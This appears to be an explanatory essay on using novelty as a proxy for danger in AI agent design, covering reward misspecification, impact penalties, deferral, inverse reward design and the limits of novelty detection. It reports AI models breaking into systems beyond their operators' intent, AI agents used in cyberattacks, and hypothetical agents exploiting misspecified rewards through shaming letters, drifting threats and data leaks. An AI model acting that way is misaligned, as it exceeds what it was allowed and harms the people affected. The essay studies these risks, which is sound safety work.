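# Novelty of outcomes as a proxy for danger in AI safety design

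## What does it mean to treat novelty as a sign of danger?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions on its own over many steps to score well on some measure of success. That measure rarely covers everything its designers care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room. If the score depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption.

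Capable agents make the list longer, because they find courses of action that nobody imagined. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who worked on them, sometimes pleasantly but often not. It also describes a home robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls. Such a robot might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables, which a rule against breaking things would not prevent.

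Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the premise that designers could program an agent to avoid all bad outcomes if they could define the full set, but that they can't do this in a complex enough environment. The proposed response is to presume that whatever has not happened before is unsafe, and to forbid it, penalize it, or leave the decision to a person. Novelty here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for harm. Like any proxy, it can fail by flagging a harmless case (a false alarm) or passing a harmful one (a missed harm).

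One reason to treat novelty as a sign of danger, suggested by Amodei and colleagues, is that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change to it is more likely to be very bad than very good. But an agent's plans are not random changes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a reason that covers deliberate plans too. In a novel situation, the agent may be optimising for the wrong picture of the world, or its reward may no longer match what the designers intended.

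### An office assistant, and some vocabulary

A software assistant chases unpaid invoices for a small firm, and one client is two weeks late. The assistant could send the standard reminder letter, which it has sent about four hundred times. It could also write to the client's customers to tell them that the client doesn't pay its bills. Nobody at the firm has ever done that, but it might well get the client to pay, and no rule forbids it because nobody thought of it. An assistant that treats novelty as a sign of danger sends the reminder, and either drops the other message or takes it to the office manager.

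The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including what is in the inbox, which invoices are open and what day it is. An *action* is one thing the assistant can do next, such as sending a letter or waiting. The assistant's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might give a 90% chance of sending a reminder and a 10% chance of waiting another day. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. In this example, the assistant gets one point for every paid invoice.

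That reward is *misspecified*, meaning it differs from what the designers want in at least some situations. It gives the same point for money that arrives after a public shaming as for money that arrives after a polite letter. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses the term this way, for a reward that assigns high values to both a target behaviour and an undesired one.

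A misspecified reward can go for years without doing damage if the assistant only meets the cases its designers had in mind. Those cases make up the *training distribution*, the range of situations from which the training examples came, such as household clients with ordinary monthly bills. A case is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from that range, such as a client who has gone bankrupt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a misspecified reward can cause harm in an OOD case. An imaginary engineer trains a robot to cross dirt and grass, using a reward that works well on all the terrain the engineer considered. The robot then encounters lava. Its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, so the reward computed from that label is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

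A *baseline* is the state or course of events with which an agent's effects are compared, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For the assistant, that means an unpaid bill and an undisturbed client. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that instead uses the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. That human, the manager in the office example, is a *mentor*, meaning a person, or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose an action on the agent's behalf.

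Something is new only relative to a *reference history*, the record of past states, actions or data. Cohen and Hutter define an *event* as a set of possible histories, each ending in an action. The event happens at this step if the history so far, followed by the next action, belongs to that set. It is an *unprecedented event* if no earlier stage of the record belonged to the set. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that suits an office assistant, in which the agent is about to do something that will probably result in an email to the White House. Because the event concerns what an action will probably bring about, the assistant can in principle check for it before sending anything.

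### What can be new, and what to do about it

An input, an action or an outcome can be new, and a test for one kind of novelty may miss the others. The *input* is new when the client who is late paying has died and the usual letter goes to a grieving family. The *action* is new when the client is ordinary but the assistant writes to the client's customers. The *outcome* can be new even when the input and the action are not. For example, an ordinary client might get an ordinary letter, but both firms have just installed automatic replies, and the two systems answer each other all night until the mail server fills up.

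The letter to the family complicates the idea of novelty, because letters of that kind are the most familiar thing the assistant produces. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) separates absolute novelty, something the agent has never seen, from contextual novelty, a familiar thing in a setting where it is very improbable. It also treats novelty as specific to an agent, so a message that is unheard of in one office may be routine in another.

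Read too literally, "never done before" describes almost every action. Cohen and Hutter consider the simplest rule, under which an agent takes only those actions it has already seen the mentor take from the current state. In a small, unchanging world that may be enough. In a complex one, the exact state hardly ever recurs (an email inbox, for example, is rarely the same twice), so the rule permits almost nothing. And if the world is changing, an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. A usable test therefore needs a standard for when a situation is similar enough to past ones. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) builds its test from a record of experience, a measure of dissimilarity, and a threshold beyond which a difference counts as novel.

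Even if the test works and the assistant flags the message to the customers as novel, the question of what should happen next remains. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) separates detecting a novel event from responding to it, and calls the best response an open problem, particularly in an emergency. The designs in the literature mostly use a mixture of three responses.

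To *forbid* is to rule the option out whatever it would earn. To *penalise* is to put a price on it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the difference with an omelette. A constraint that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would stop it from breaking eggs, however large the reward for breakfast. Under a penalty the agent collects, at each step,

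reward − β × (deviation from the baseline),

where β sets how much the deviation costs. A well-chosen β lets the eggs through, since the omelette is worth a lot, and still makes it worthwhile to walk around a vase. Krakovna and colleagues apply the formula to changes in the environment, but a novelty score could take the place of the deviation. The line between the two responses blurs at the extreme, because a large enough penalty amounts to a ban.

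An agent that *defers* lets a mentor choose. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks for help when its current state is too far from those it has experienced, and the mentor demonstrates what to do. Unlike a ban, deferral lets the mentor approve a new idea that happens to be good. But it takes human attention, which is limited. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) argues that guards that label every action either safe or unsafe push each uncertain case onto users, and so train them to approve alerts without checking them. Its own guard for office agents chooses whether to execute, ask or refuse. That guard sorts actions by risk, not novelty, but the same reason for separating "ask" from "refuse" applies to both.

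The table shows where the main designs fit. In it, *pessimism* means choosing the action whose worst case is best across the world models the agent still finds plausible. A *KL penalty* lowers a trained agent's reward as its action probabilities move away from those of a *base policy*, the trusted or imitative policy that its designers want it to stay close to.

| Design | What the test examines | Response |
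|---|---|---|
| Repeat only what the mentor did in this state (the simple rule in Cohen and Hutter) | Action, given the exact state | Forbid |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Event: an action together with its likely outcome | Penalise by assuming the worst; defer if every option then looks worthless |
| Golden Handcuffs agent (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Event | Penalise through the possibility of a very large loss; defer when expected value falls too low |
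| KL penalty (Cohen and colleagues) | Action | Penalise |
| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Input | Penalise through risk-averse planning; asking for help is an alternative |
| Help in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | Input | Defer |
| Impact penalty (Krakovna and colleagues) | Change from a baseline, whether or not the change is new | Penalise |

Only the crudest design in the table relies on an outright ban. The impact penalty is included for contrast. It is also an attempt at a general safeguard, but it penalizes the changes an agent makes, whether or not they are new.

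### Uncertainty, irreversibility and size

Novelty is easy to confuse with three related ideas, and many of the examples that make novelty look dangerous are persuasive partly because they also involve one of those ideas.

Uncertainty is the concept closest to novelty, and *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally defines novelty in similar terms, as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". But an outcome can be uncertain without being novel. An assistant that has sent four hundred payment reminders still can't tell whether a particular client will pay. The assistant can also be confident about something new. Nobody has ever deleted the firm's whole invoice archive, but any decent model can predict that the invoices would be gone. So a trigger based on uncertainty will not always fire when a trigger based on novelty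 would. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent with an uncertainty trigger, in which a small language model proposes each action along with an uncertainty score, and a larger model takes over when the score is too high. If the small model were confident about deleting the archive, the larger one would not take over.

One kind of uncertainty is very close to novelty. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows the odds but not the result. Someone facing Knightian uncertainty doesn't know the odds either. Ebtekar and Cohen say their notion of novelty captures this condition, ignorance about circumstances for which the agent has no learned model.

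Irreversibility and novelty are different properties. Breaking an egg can't be undone, but cooks do it every day. If the assistant sorted the firm's invoices into folders by colour, that would be new for the firm but would take only a minute to undo. Still, irreversibility explains much of the worry about new things. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for errors that no later good performance can make up for, such as a car crash. If every mistake were repairable, we could learn by trying new things without lasting harm.

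The size of an effect, or its impact, is also distinct from its novelty. When the assistant runs the monthly payroll, it moves more money than in all its other work combined, but it has done so every month. When it tries a new typeface on the reminder letter, it does something unprecedented but trivial. Size also differs from irreversibility. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents notice risk, using scenarios that vary along six separate dimensions. These include the intensity, scale and reversibility of the harm, but not novelty.

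### Two objections

One objection to treating novelty as a sign of danger is that beneficial progress is unprecedented too. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that, as Dharna and colleagues recount, went against centuries of conventional wisdom and opened up new strategies for human players. The other objection is that "new" is hard to define, especially for agents whose job is to produce new things. Even for a robot in an office, Amodei and colleagues observe, a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the environment is represented.

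## How closely does novelty track harm?

Both objections matter less if novelty is a strong sign of harm. Its strength depends on how often harmful actions look new and how often harmless ones do. If 90% of an assistant's harmful actions look new and 10% of its harmless ones do, learning that an action looks new multiplies the odds that it is harmful by nine, the ratio of the two rates. If the rates were equal, novelty would carry no information about harm.

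The track record of familiar actions has no bearing on the ratio, though it is the most intuitive of several reasons people give for expecting the ratio to be high.

### What a clean record is worth

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the value of a clean record. Suppose that each trial of an action has the same chance p of causing harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

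(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 safe trials, the bound on the chance of harm is 0.3%. For the office assistant's 400 reminder letters, it is 0.75%. An action with no trials has no bound, because any p from 0 to 1 is consistent with having no data.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of some unobserved effects. That is because it gives an upper bound, not an estimate. The record puts no limit on the harm a new typeface might do, but the typeface is almost certainly harmless. The lack of a safety record is not evidence of danger. The probable danger of a new action depends on what else the agent or its designers know about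 similar actions. For someone who knows nothing else, Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession puts the chance of harm on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless trials. For an untried action, that chance is one half, which is absurd for a typeface because everyone knows something about typefaces.

The rule doesn't support a sharp line at the first occurrence either. One safe trial lowers the bound from 100% to 95%, and ten lower it to about 26%. A design that blocks an action the first time and waves it through the second has put its boundary at a point where the evidence barely changes. (An action that has exactly the same effects every time is an exception, since one trial settles the matter.)

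A clean record can also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When a study reports no harm from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The assistant's log records four hundred letters and no complaints, but it wouldn't show a client who took offence and left without complaining. And even an upper bound of 0.75% on the chance of harm per letter is compatible with a 95% chance of at least one harm in the next four hundred. The firm can accept that risk if the harm is an annoyed client, but not if it is bankruptcy.

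Some harms can't appear in any record, because nobody would be left to keep it. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of an event that would permanently wipe out life on Earth. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. A long history without such a catastrophe might mean that the risk is low, or only that the people looking back on it were lucky.

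In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to estimate a limit on the yearly rate of natural extinction. If that rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but ruled out.

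Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then corrected for the bias, using several models of how early humans became capable of studying their own past. In one model, this takes a single lucky step that could happen at any time. The corrected bounds stay within a factor of two of the originals, even if the step would take more than 20 billion years on average. This is because where species die out quickly, the few that produce scientists do so unusually early, and those scientists look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still good evidence of a low extinction rate. The bias becomes severe only if observers need a nearly fixed and very long time to emerge, which the researchers find implausible.

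The anthropic shadow is therefore probably a modest correction to estimates of old, constant risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress a limit that matters more for novelty, which is that they can offer no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. Although two hundred thousand years of human survival are strong evidence about asteroids, they are no evidence about a machine built last year. A milder form of the selection effect could also distort the safety records of AI systems. A vendor who counts incident-free months across the assistants still in service leaves out any that customers switched off after an accident.

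### A world that people have already arranged

To get a ratio above one, we need a reason to think that new things are worse than familiar ones, not merely less well known. Amodei and colleagues offer one when they remark that the world is already fairly good by human standards. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned a version of this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

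Their example is a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Relatively few ways of moving around would have left it intact, so the robot can infer that Alice was being careful and that it should be too.

For each of many reward functions that Alice might have, the algorithm computes how likely a person with that reward would have been to leave the room in its present state, summing over all the pasts that could have led there. It picks the reward that makes the present state most likely, and the robot acts on a weighted sum of that reward and its explicit instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in small grid worlds. One followed its stated reward literally, another was penalized for any deviation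 from the starting state, and the third used relative reachability, a penalty from Krakovna and colleagues that applies when an action makes other states harder to reach.

| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty on deviation | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
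| Harvest apples without any instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Put a battery in the train, when the reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Put a battery in the train, when the reward doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

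A penalty on change protects the vase, as the argument predicts, but it does badly when people want something to keep moving. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train does not move. When the train was about to run out of power, both penalties counted replacing the battery as a side effect.

The last row matters most for novelty. Alice's route never passed near that vase, so its survival was no evidence of what Alice wanted. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight of about zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. When Shah and colleagues withheld where Alice had started, the algorithm had to consider routes on which Alice could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. That something never happened suggests people don't want it only if they had the opportunity to do it. The longer the vase has stood unbroken in Alice's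 way, the better the evidence that Alice cares about it.

Any firm with an unpaid bill could send a message like the assistant's to the client's customers. If firms have always had that option and hardly ever take it, there is probably something wrong with it. The assistant might instead consider reading ten years of every client's correspondence overnight to work out which clients would pay fastest if threatened. That is also absent from the record, but until recently nobody could have done it, so its absence is no evidence of whether people would object. They would, but we know that from other sources. A more capable agent will have more options that were previously impossible, so the argument from an arranged world gets weaker as agents improve.

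Shah and colleagues also point out that an algorithm that attributes the state of the world to human choices won't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human effort didn't put it there. A presumption against unprecedented outcomes would still protect the oxygen, since it doesn't depend on how the oxygen got there. However, these experiments are demonstrations in toy worlds, where the robot knew exactly how its surroundings worked and people had chosen the relevant features by hand. They make the argument precise, but they don't measure how often a new outcome in an office or a power station is bad.

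### Where the designers never checked the reward

The lava example from *Inverse Reward Design* rests on a different idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward as evidence about what its designer wants, but as good evidence only for situations in which the designer tested it.

In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as how much dirt, grass and lava it crosses. Write w̃ for the weights that the designer chose and w* for the weights that would express what the designer wants. The model assumes that

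P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where φ̃ holds the average features of the routes an agent takes in training when it follows w̃, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. In words, designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The designer's choice then reveals a fair amount about grass and nothing about lava. The robot draws a sample of weightings that fit this evidence and judges each step of a route by whichever weighting makes it look worst.

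Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the experiment in a grid world called Lavaland and counted the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simple versions, the robot could sense lava directly but had no trustworthy reward weight for it. The robot reliably avoided the lava, while one that took its reward literally might often fail to. One of these versions gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one read "grass" and the other "target". Only the combination of readings was new, and the robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

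In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, with no category for lava. The method still helped. But every robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell "target".

In Lavaland, all unfamiliar terrain is lava, so the experiment can show whether the robot fails to avoid a harm but not whether it avoids something harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same cautious planning would steer the robot away from "a giant pot of gold". The model leaves the robot equally unsure whether unfamiliar terrain is good or bad, and the planner then assumes the worst.

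Errors in both directions don't cancel out, though, because an agent that searches for high scores is drawn to the options it overrates and ignores the ones it underrates. If it chooses among a hundred unfamiliar options, all of them worthless, and its estimates of their value are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With an estimate that high, the agent will pick that option over a familiar one that is reliably worth two points. The loss comes from selecting the largest overestimate, since the chosen option is no worse than the other unfamiliar ones.

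This seems to me the best reason to link novelty with harm, but it supports a narrower claim than "new means dangerous". It applies to new options that an agent selected because they scored well, and it gets stronger as the agent considers more options. It has little force for a new client or tax form that turns up without the agent selecting it. It also assumes that the reward is accurate in familiar situations, but many rewards aren't, such as the assistant's one point per paid invoice, which was wrong from the first day.

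### Harms that look familiar

Recent cyberattacks suggest that many harmful actions wouldn't look new. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that people carried out with AI agents. Johnson (2026) recounts in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers used software originally meant for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. NCSC officials noted that none of the vulnerabilities or attacks were novel. Attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost.

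In one case in Johnson, an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a weakness that lets an outsider slip database commands into an ordinary input field. Programmers have known about such flaws for decades. Speed also stood out in a ransomware attack called JadePuffer. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that an AI agent in that attack rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on.

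In those cases a person wanted the harm, but AI models have also broken into systems that their operators never meant them to reach. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

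How much this counts against a novelty test depends on the reference history. SQL injection is an old attack that appears many times in a language model's training text. But it would be entirely new in the log of an assistant that chases invoices, so a test against that log should catch it. The same test would miss it in an attacker's agent, whose log is full of break-ins. The cyberattack evidence therefore counts more against designs that compare an agent with a broad record of what people do than against designs that compare it with its own narrow history.

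There are two reasons to be cautious about the NCSC's finding. The agency sees only the incidents that victims notice and report, and a new technique is more likely to go unnoticed. The share of familiar attacks may also be falling. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC publicised a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all twelve of its attempts, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven that ran to completion. The models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its test networks before. The network had no defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended. Even so, the result suggests that "AI attacks are never novel" describes attacks in autumn 2026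 but is not a general rule.

The NCSC also observed that the current attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's caveat that this may change if future tools are built for stealth. Noise counts as novelty if the test looks at totals, since fifty thousand failed logins in an hour may be unprecedented. A test that examines actions one at a time would miss the pattern because each failed login is routine.

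An office assistant can cause harm through familiar actions even when no one is attacking it. Suppose it empties the downloads folder every Friday, and one Friday the folder contains the only copy of a signed contract. Or suppose a dishonest supplier bills the firm twice for one delivery, and the assistant pays both bills. The second payment matches the first in every detail except the date, so a novelty test would rate it among the assistant's safest actions.

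Harm that accumulates slowly is harder to deal with. Suppose the assistant makes its reminder letter slightly firmer each week because firmer letters bring in more money. Each version is close to the one before, and once sent, it joins the reference history and makes the next version look normal. After two years the firm is sending threats, though no letter was new enough to flag. A test against a frozen copy of the original letters would catch the drift, but it would also flag every legitimate change since.

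Harm can also come from a sequence of ordinary steps. Every week, the assistant exports the client list for the accountant, compresses files to save space, and emails attachments to a contractor. If it does all three in a row with the same file, it leaks the client list. Cohen and Hutter's definition of an event allows for this, since a whole sequence can count as one event. But almost every sequence is new, because an assistant with 50 routine actions has about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten steps. Someone therefore has to decide which sequences matter, which seems much like writing the list of bad outcomes that nobody could write in the first place.

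### How many flags would be real?

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a novelty test flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative and generous, and the next section covers the error rates of real detectors. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 50,090 flagged actions, only about one in 530 is harmful.

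Now suppose that half the harmful actions look familiar, and that the test flags those at the same 5% rate as harmless actions. It catches 47.5 of the 50 that look new and 2.5 of the 50 that look familiar, or 50 of the 100 harmful actions.

| Per million actions | All harms look new | Half the harms look familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that the test flags | 95 | 50 |
| Harmful actions that the test passes | 5 | 50 |
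| Harmless actions that the test flags | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Flags for each real harm | About 530 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged action is harmful | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| Chance that an unflagged action is harmful | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 19,000 |

When half of the harms look familiar, the flags become about half as reliable, which may be tolerable. The change in the last row is much larger. Passing the test cuts an action's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 190,000 when all harms look new, but only to 1 in 19,000 when half look familiar. A firm that stopped checking familiar actions because it had a novelty test would be making a serious mistake.

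A flag still raises the odds of harm in both cases, by a factor of 19 if all harms look new and by a factor of 10 if half of them do. Whether that justifies blocking the action depends on the stakes. If half the harms look familiar, a ban on flagged actions stops 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, so it is worthwhile only if the average harm is more than 1,000 times as bad as the firm's loss from giving up a harmless action. The destruction of the firm's accounts would easily be that bad, but a clumsy letter would not.

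The base rate of harm also affects how often a flag is correct. If 1 action in 100 is harmful, about one in six of the original test's flags is correct. An agent that searches hard for ways to exploit a flawed reward could plausibly reach that rate of harmful actions, and so could an agent under attack.

I think these arguments support a weak to moderate link between novelty and harm. There is reason to think that new actions are harmful more often than familiar ones, especially when an agent chose them for their high scores. For an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, novelty could plausibly raise the odds of harm tenfold. But if harm is very rare to begin with, a given new action is still probably harmless. The tenfold figure also requires that harmless actions rarely look new. If an assistant writes advertisements, half of its harmless work might look new, and then even a test that caught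 every harmful action could only double the odds that a flagged action is harmful.

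## How can a system tell that something is new?

How often a harmless action looks new depends largely on how much detail the system records. The office assistant has already sent 400 reminder letters and is about to send another. If the log stores the exact text of each letter and the second it was sent, every letter looks new and raises a false alarm. If the log stores only "sent an email", the next reminder has 400 precedents, but so does a message that shames the client by telling its customers about the unpaid bill, and the system misses that harm.

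The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the log describes each message with yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions money. Three features allow eight kinds of message, and a few hundred varied messages will probably cover them all. Twenty features allow about a million kinds, so a log of four hundred messages covers at most 0.04% of them, and almost any unusual combination will be new.

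The choice of features matters more than the number, though a sensible number may be somewhere between three and twenty. A system with ten features about typefaces, greetings and days of the week would flag a new font but let the message to the customers through. A single feature, whether the assistant has ever written to this recipient about this client, would be enough to flag that message.

### No neutral measure of similarity

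A system has to choose which features to count. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting all of them equally doesn't work. His result is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because, on such a count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three messages (a reminder to one client, a reminder to another, and the message to the customers) can form eight groups, including the empty group and the group of all three. If membership of each group counts as a property, the two reminders share two properties, because they are together in the group that contains only them and in the group of all three. The first reminder and the message to the customers also share two, for the same reason. In general, any two of *n* objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible properties. The reminders look more alike only if we have already decided that some properties matter more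 than others.

*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) treats the idea that all things are equally similar as absurd, and considers which assumptions to give up to avoid it, including some about infinity. A working system avoids it more simply by using a limited set of features, but the result of the novelty test then depends on who or what chose them.

The record of past events doesn't determine which features to use either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue". In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before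 the date is blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates that we can project onto new cases and predicates that we can't.

Novelty tests need the same distinction. If every letter in the assistant's log has the property "sent before 2027", the first letter of January 2027 is unprecedented. No sensible person would use that feature to judge danger, but nothing in the log rules it out. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

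### What a perfect model of the data leaves open

A system could try to detect new cases by learning how common each kind of case is and flagging the rare ones. For quantities that vary continuously, such as lengths, the usual measure is *density*, the probability per unit of the quantity, but density depends on how someone chose to express the quantity.

Suppose a firm sells square panes of glass with sides of up to one metre, and its orders spread evenly over that range. Call the length of the side X. Its density is 1 everywhere from 0 to 1, so an order for a 0.1-metre pane is exactly as typical as an order for a 0.9-metre one. Now suppose the log records the area, Z = X², instead. It still contains the same information, because each side gives one area and each area gives one side. But the densities change, according to the change-of-variables formula:

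p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Here f converts the old description into the new one, and f′ is its slope. For areas, f(x) = x² and f′(x) = 2x, so the density of the area is 1/(2x), which is 5 for the small pane and about 0.56 for the large one. The densities differ because squaring squeezes small numbers together and spreads large ones apart. The 1% of orders with sides between 0.10 and 0.11 metres have areas between 0.0100 and 0.0121 square metres, so the same probability falls in a range about a fifth as wide.

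A test that flags low densities would now treat the large pane as the more unusual order. If the log recorded the square root of the side, the densities would be 0.63 for the small pane and 1.90 for the large one, and the small pane would look more unusual. With several measurements, the slope in the formula becomes the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the new description stretches or squeezes volume around a point.

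Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this formula to show that the trouble remains even if the system knows the true density exactly. They also propose the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector should give the same answer under any continuous, reversible change of description. Whether an order counts as strange should therefore not depend on which column the clerk fills in.

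Density tests violate the principle about as badly as possible, because for almost any way of scoring the points, some reversible change of description gives each point a density equal to its score. When each point consists of two or more measurements, such a change can even swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

A refinement called the typicality test has the same problem. It is used because the densest point can be one that practically never occurs. A bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 standard deviations away from it. The test therefore flags points whose log density is far above or below the average. But under mild conditions there is always a reversible description of the data that spreads it evenly. Every point then has the same density, so every point passes the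 test.

Le Lan and Dinh also construct an image made mostly of pixels in shades of black, with a few white pixels and a very few of one particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, but a density test flags only the dark grey ones. The black pixels are spread over many shades while the white ones fall within a tiny range of colour, so the two groups have equal density.

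One way to avoid this dependence on description is to use a *density ratio*, which divides the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution, a guess about where anomalies come from. A change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels. For the panes, a designer might guess that strange orders would spread evenly over area. The ratio is then 1/(2x) whether the log records sides or areas, which gives 5 and 0.56 again. Large panes therefore looked strange in the area log because of an unstated guess about anomalies. The ratio makes that guess explicit, but somebody still has to make it, whereas novelty was appealing because nobody would need to say in advance what trouble looks like.

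The formula doesn't apply to text and other discrete data, but the same problem arises there. Renaming categories doesn't change their probabilities, but splitting or merging them does. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of a language model dividing text into tokens, the chunks it reads.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that works for every description, but they don't show that detectors fail on the descriptions people use. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that practitioners rarely choose features that defeat the test. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out some conditions under which a system can learn to detect OOD cases from familiar examples alone. Even if familiar and new cases never overlap, the system may still be unable to learn to separate them, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries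 and a new case could lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one.

Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width separates familiar cases from new ones. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of an example it has seen and reject the rest. Detection also becomes learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly enough. But distance and smoothness both depend on the features used. If a threatening letter differs from a polite one by three words, a distance that counts differing words will put the two close together.

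### What a classifier's features can detect

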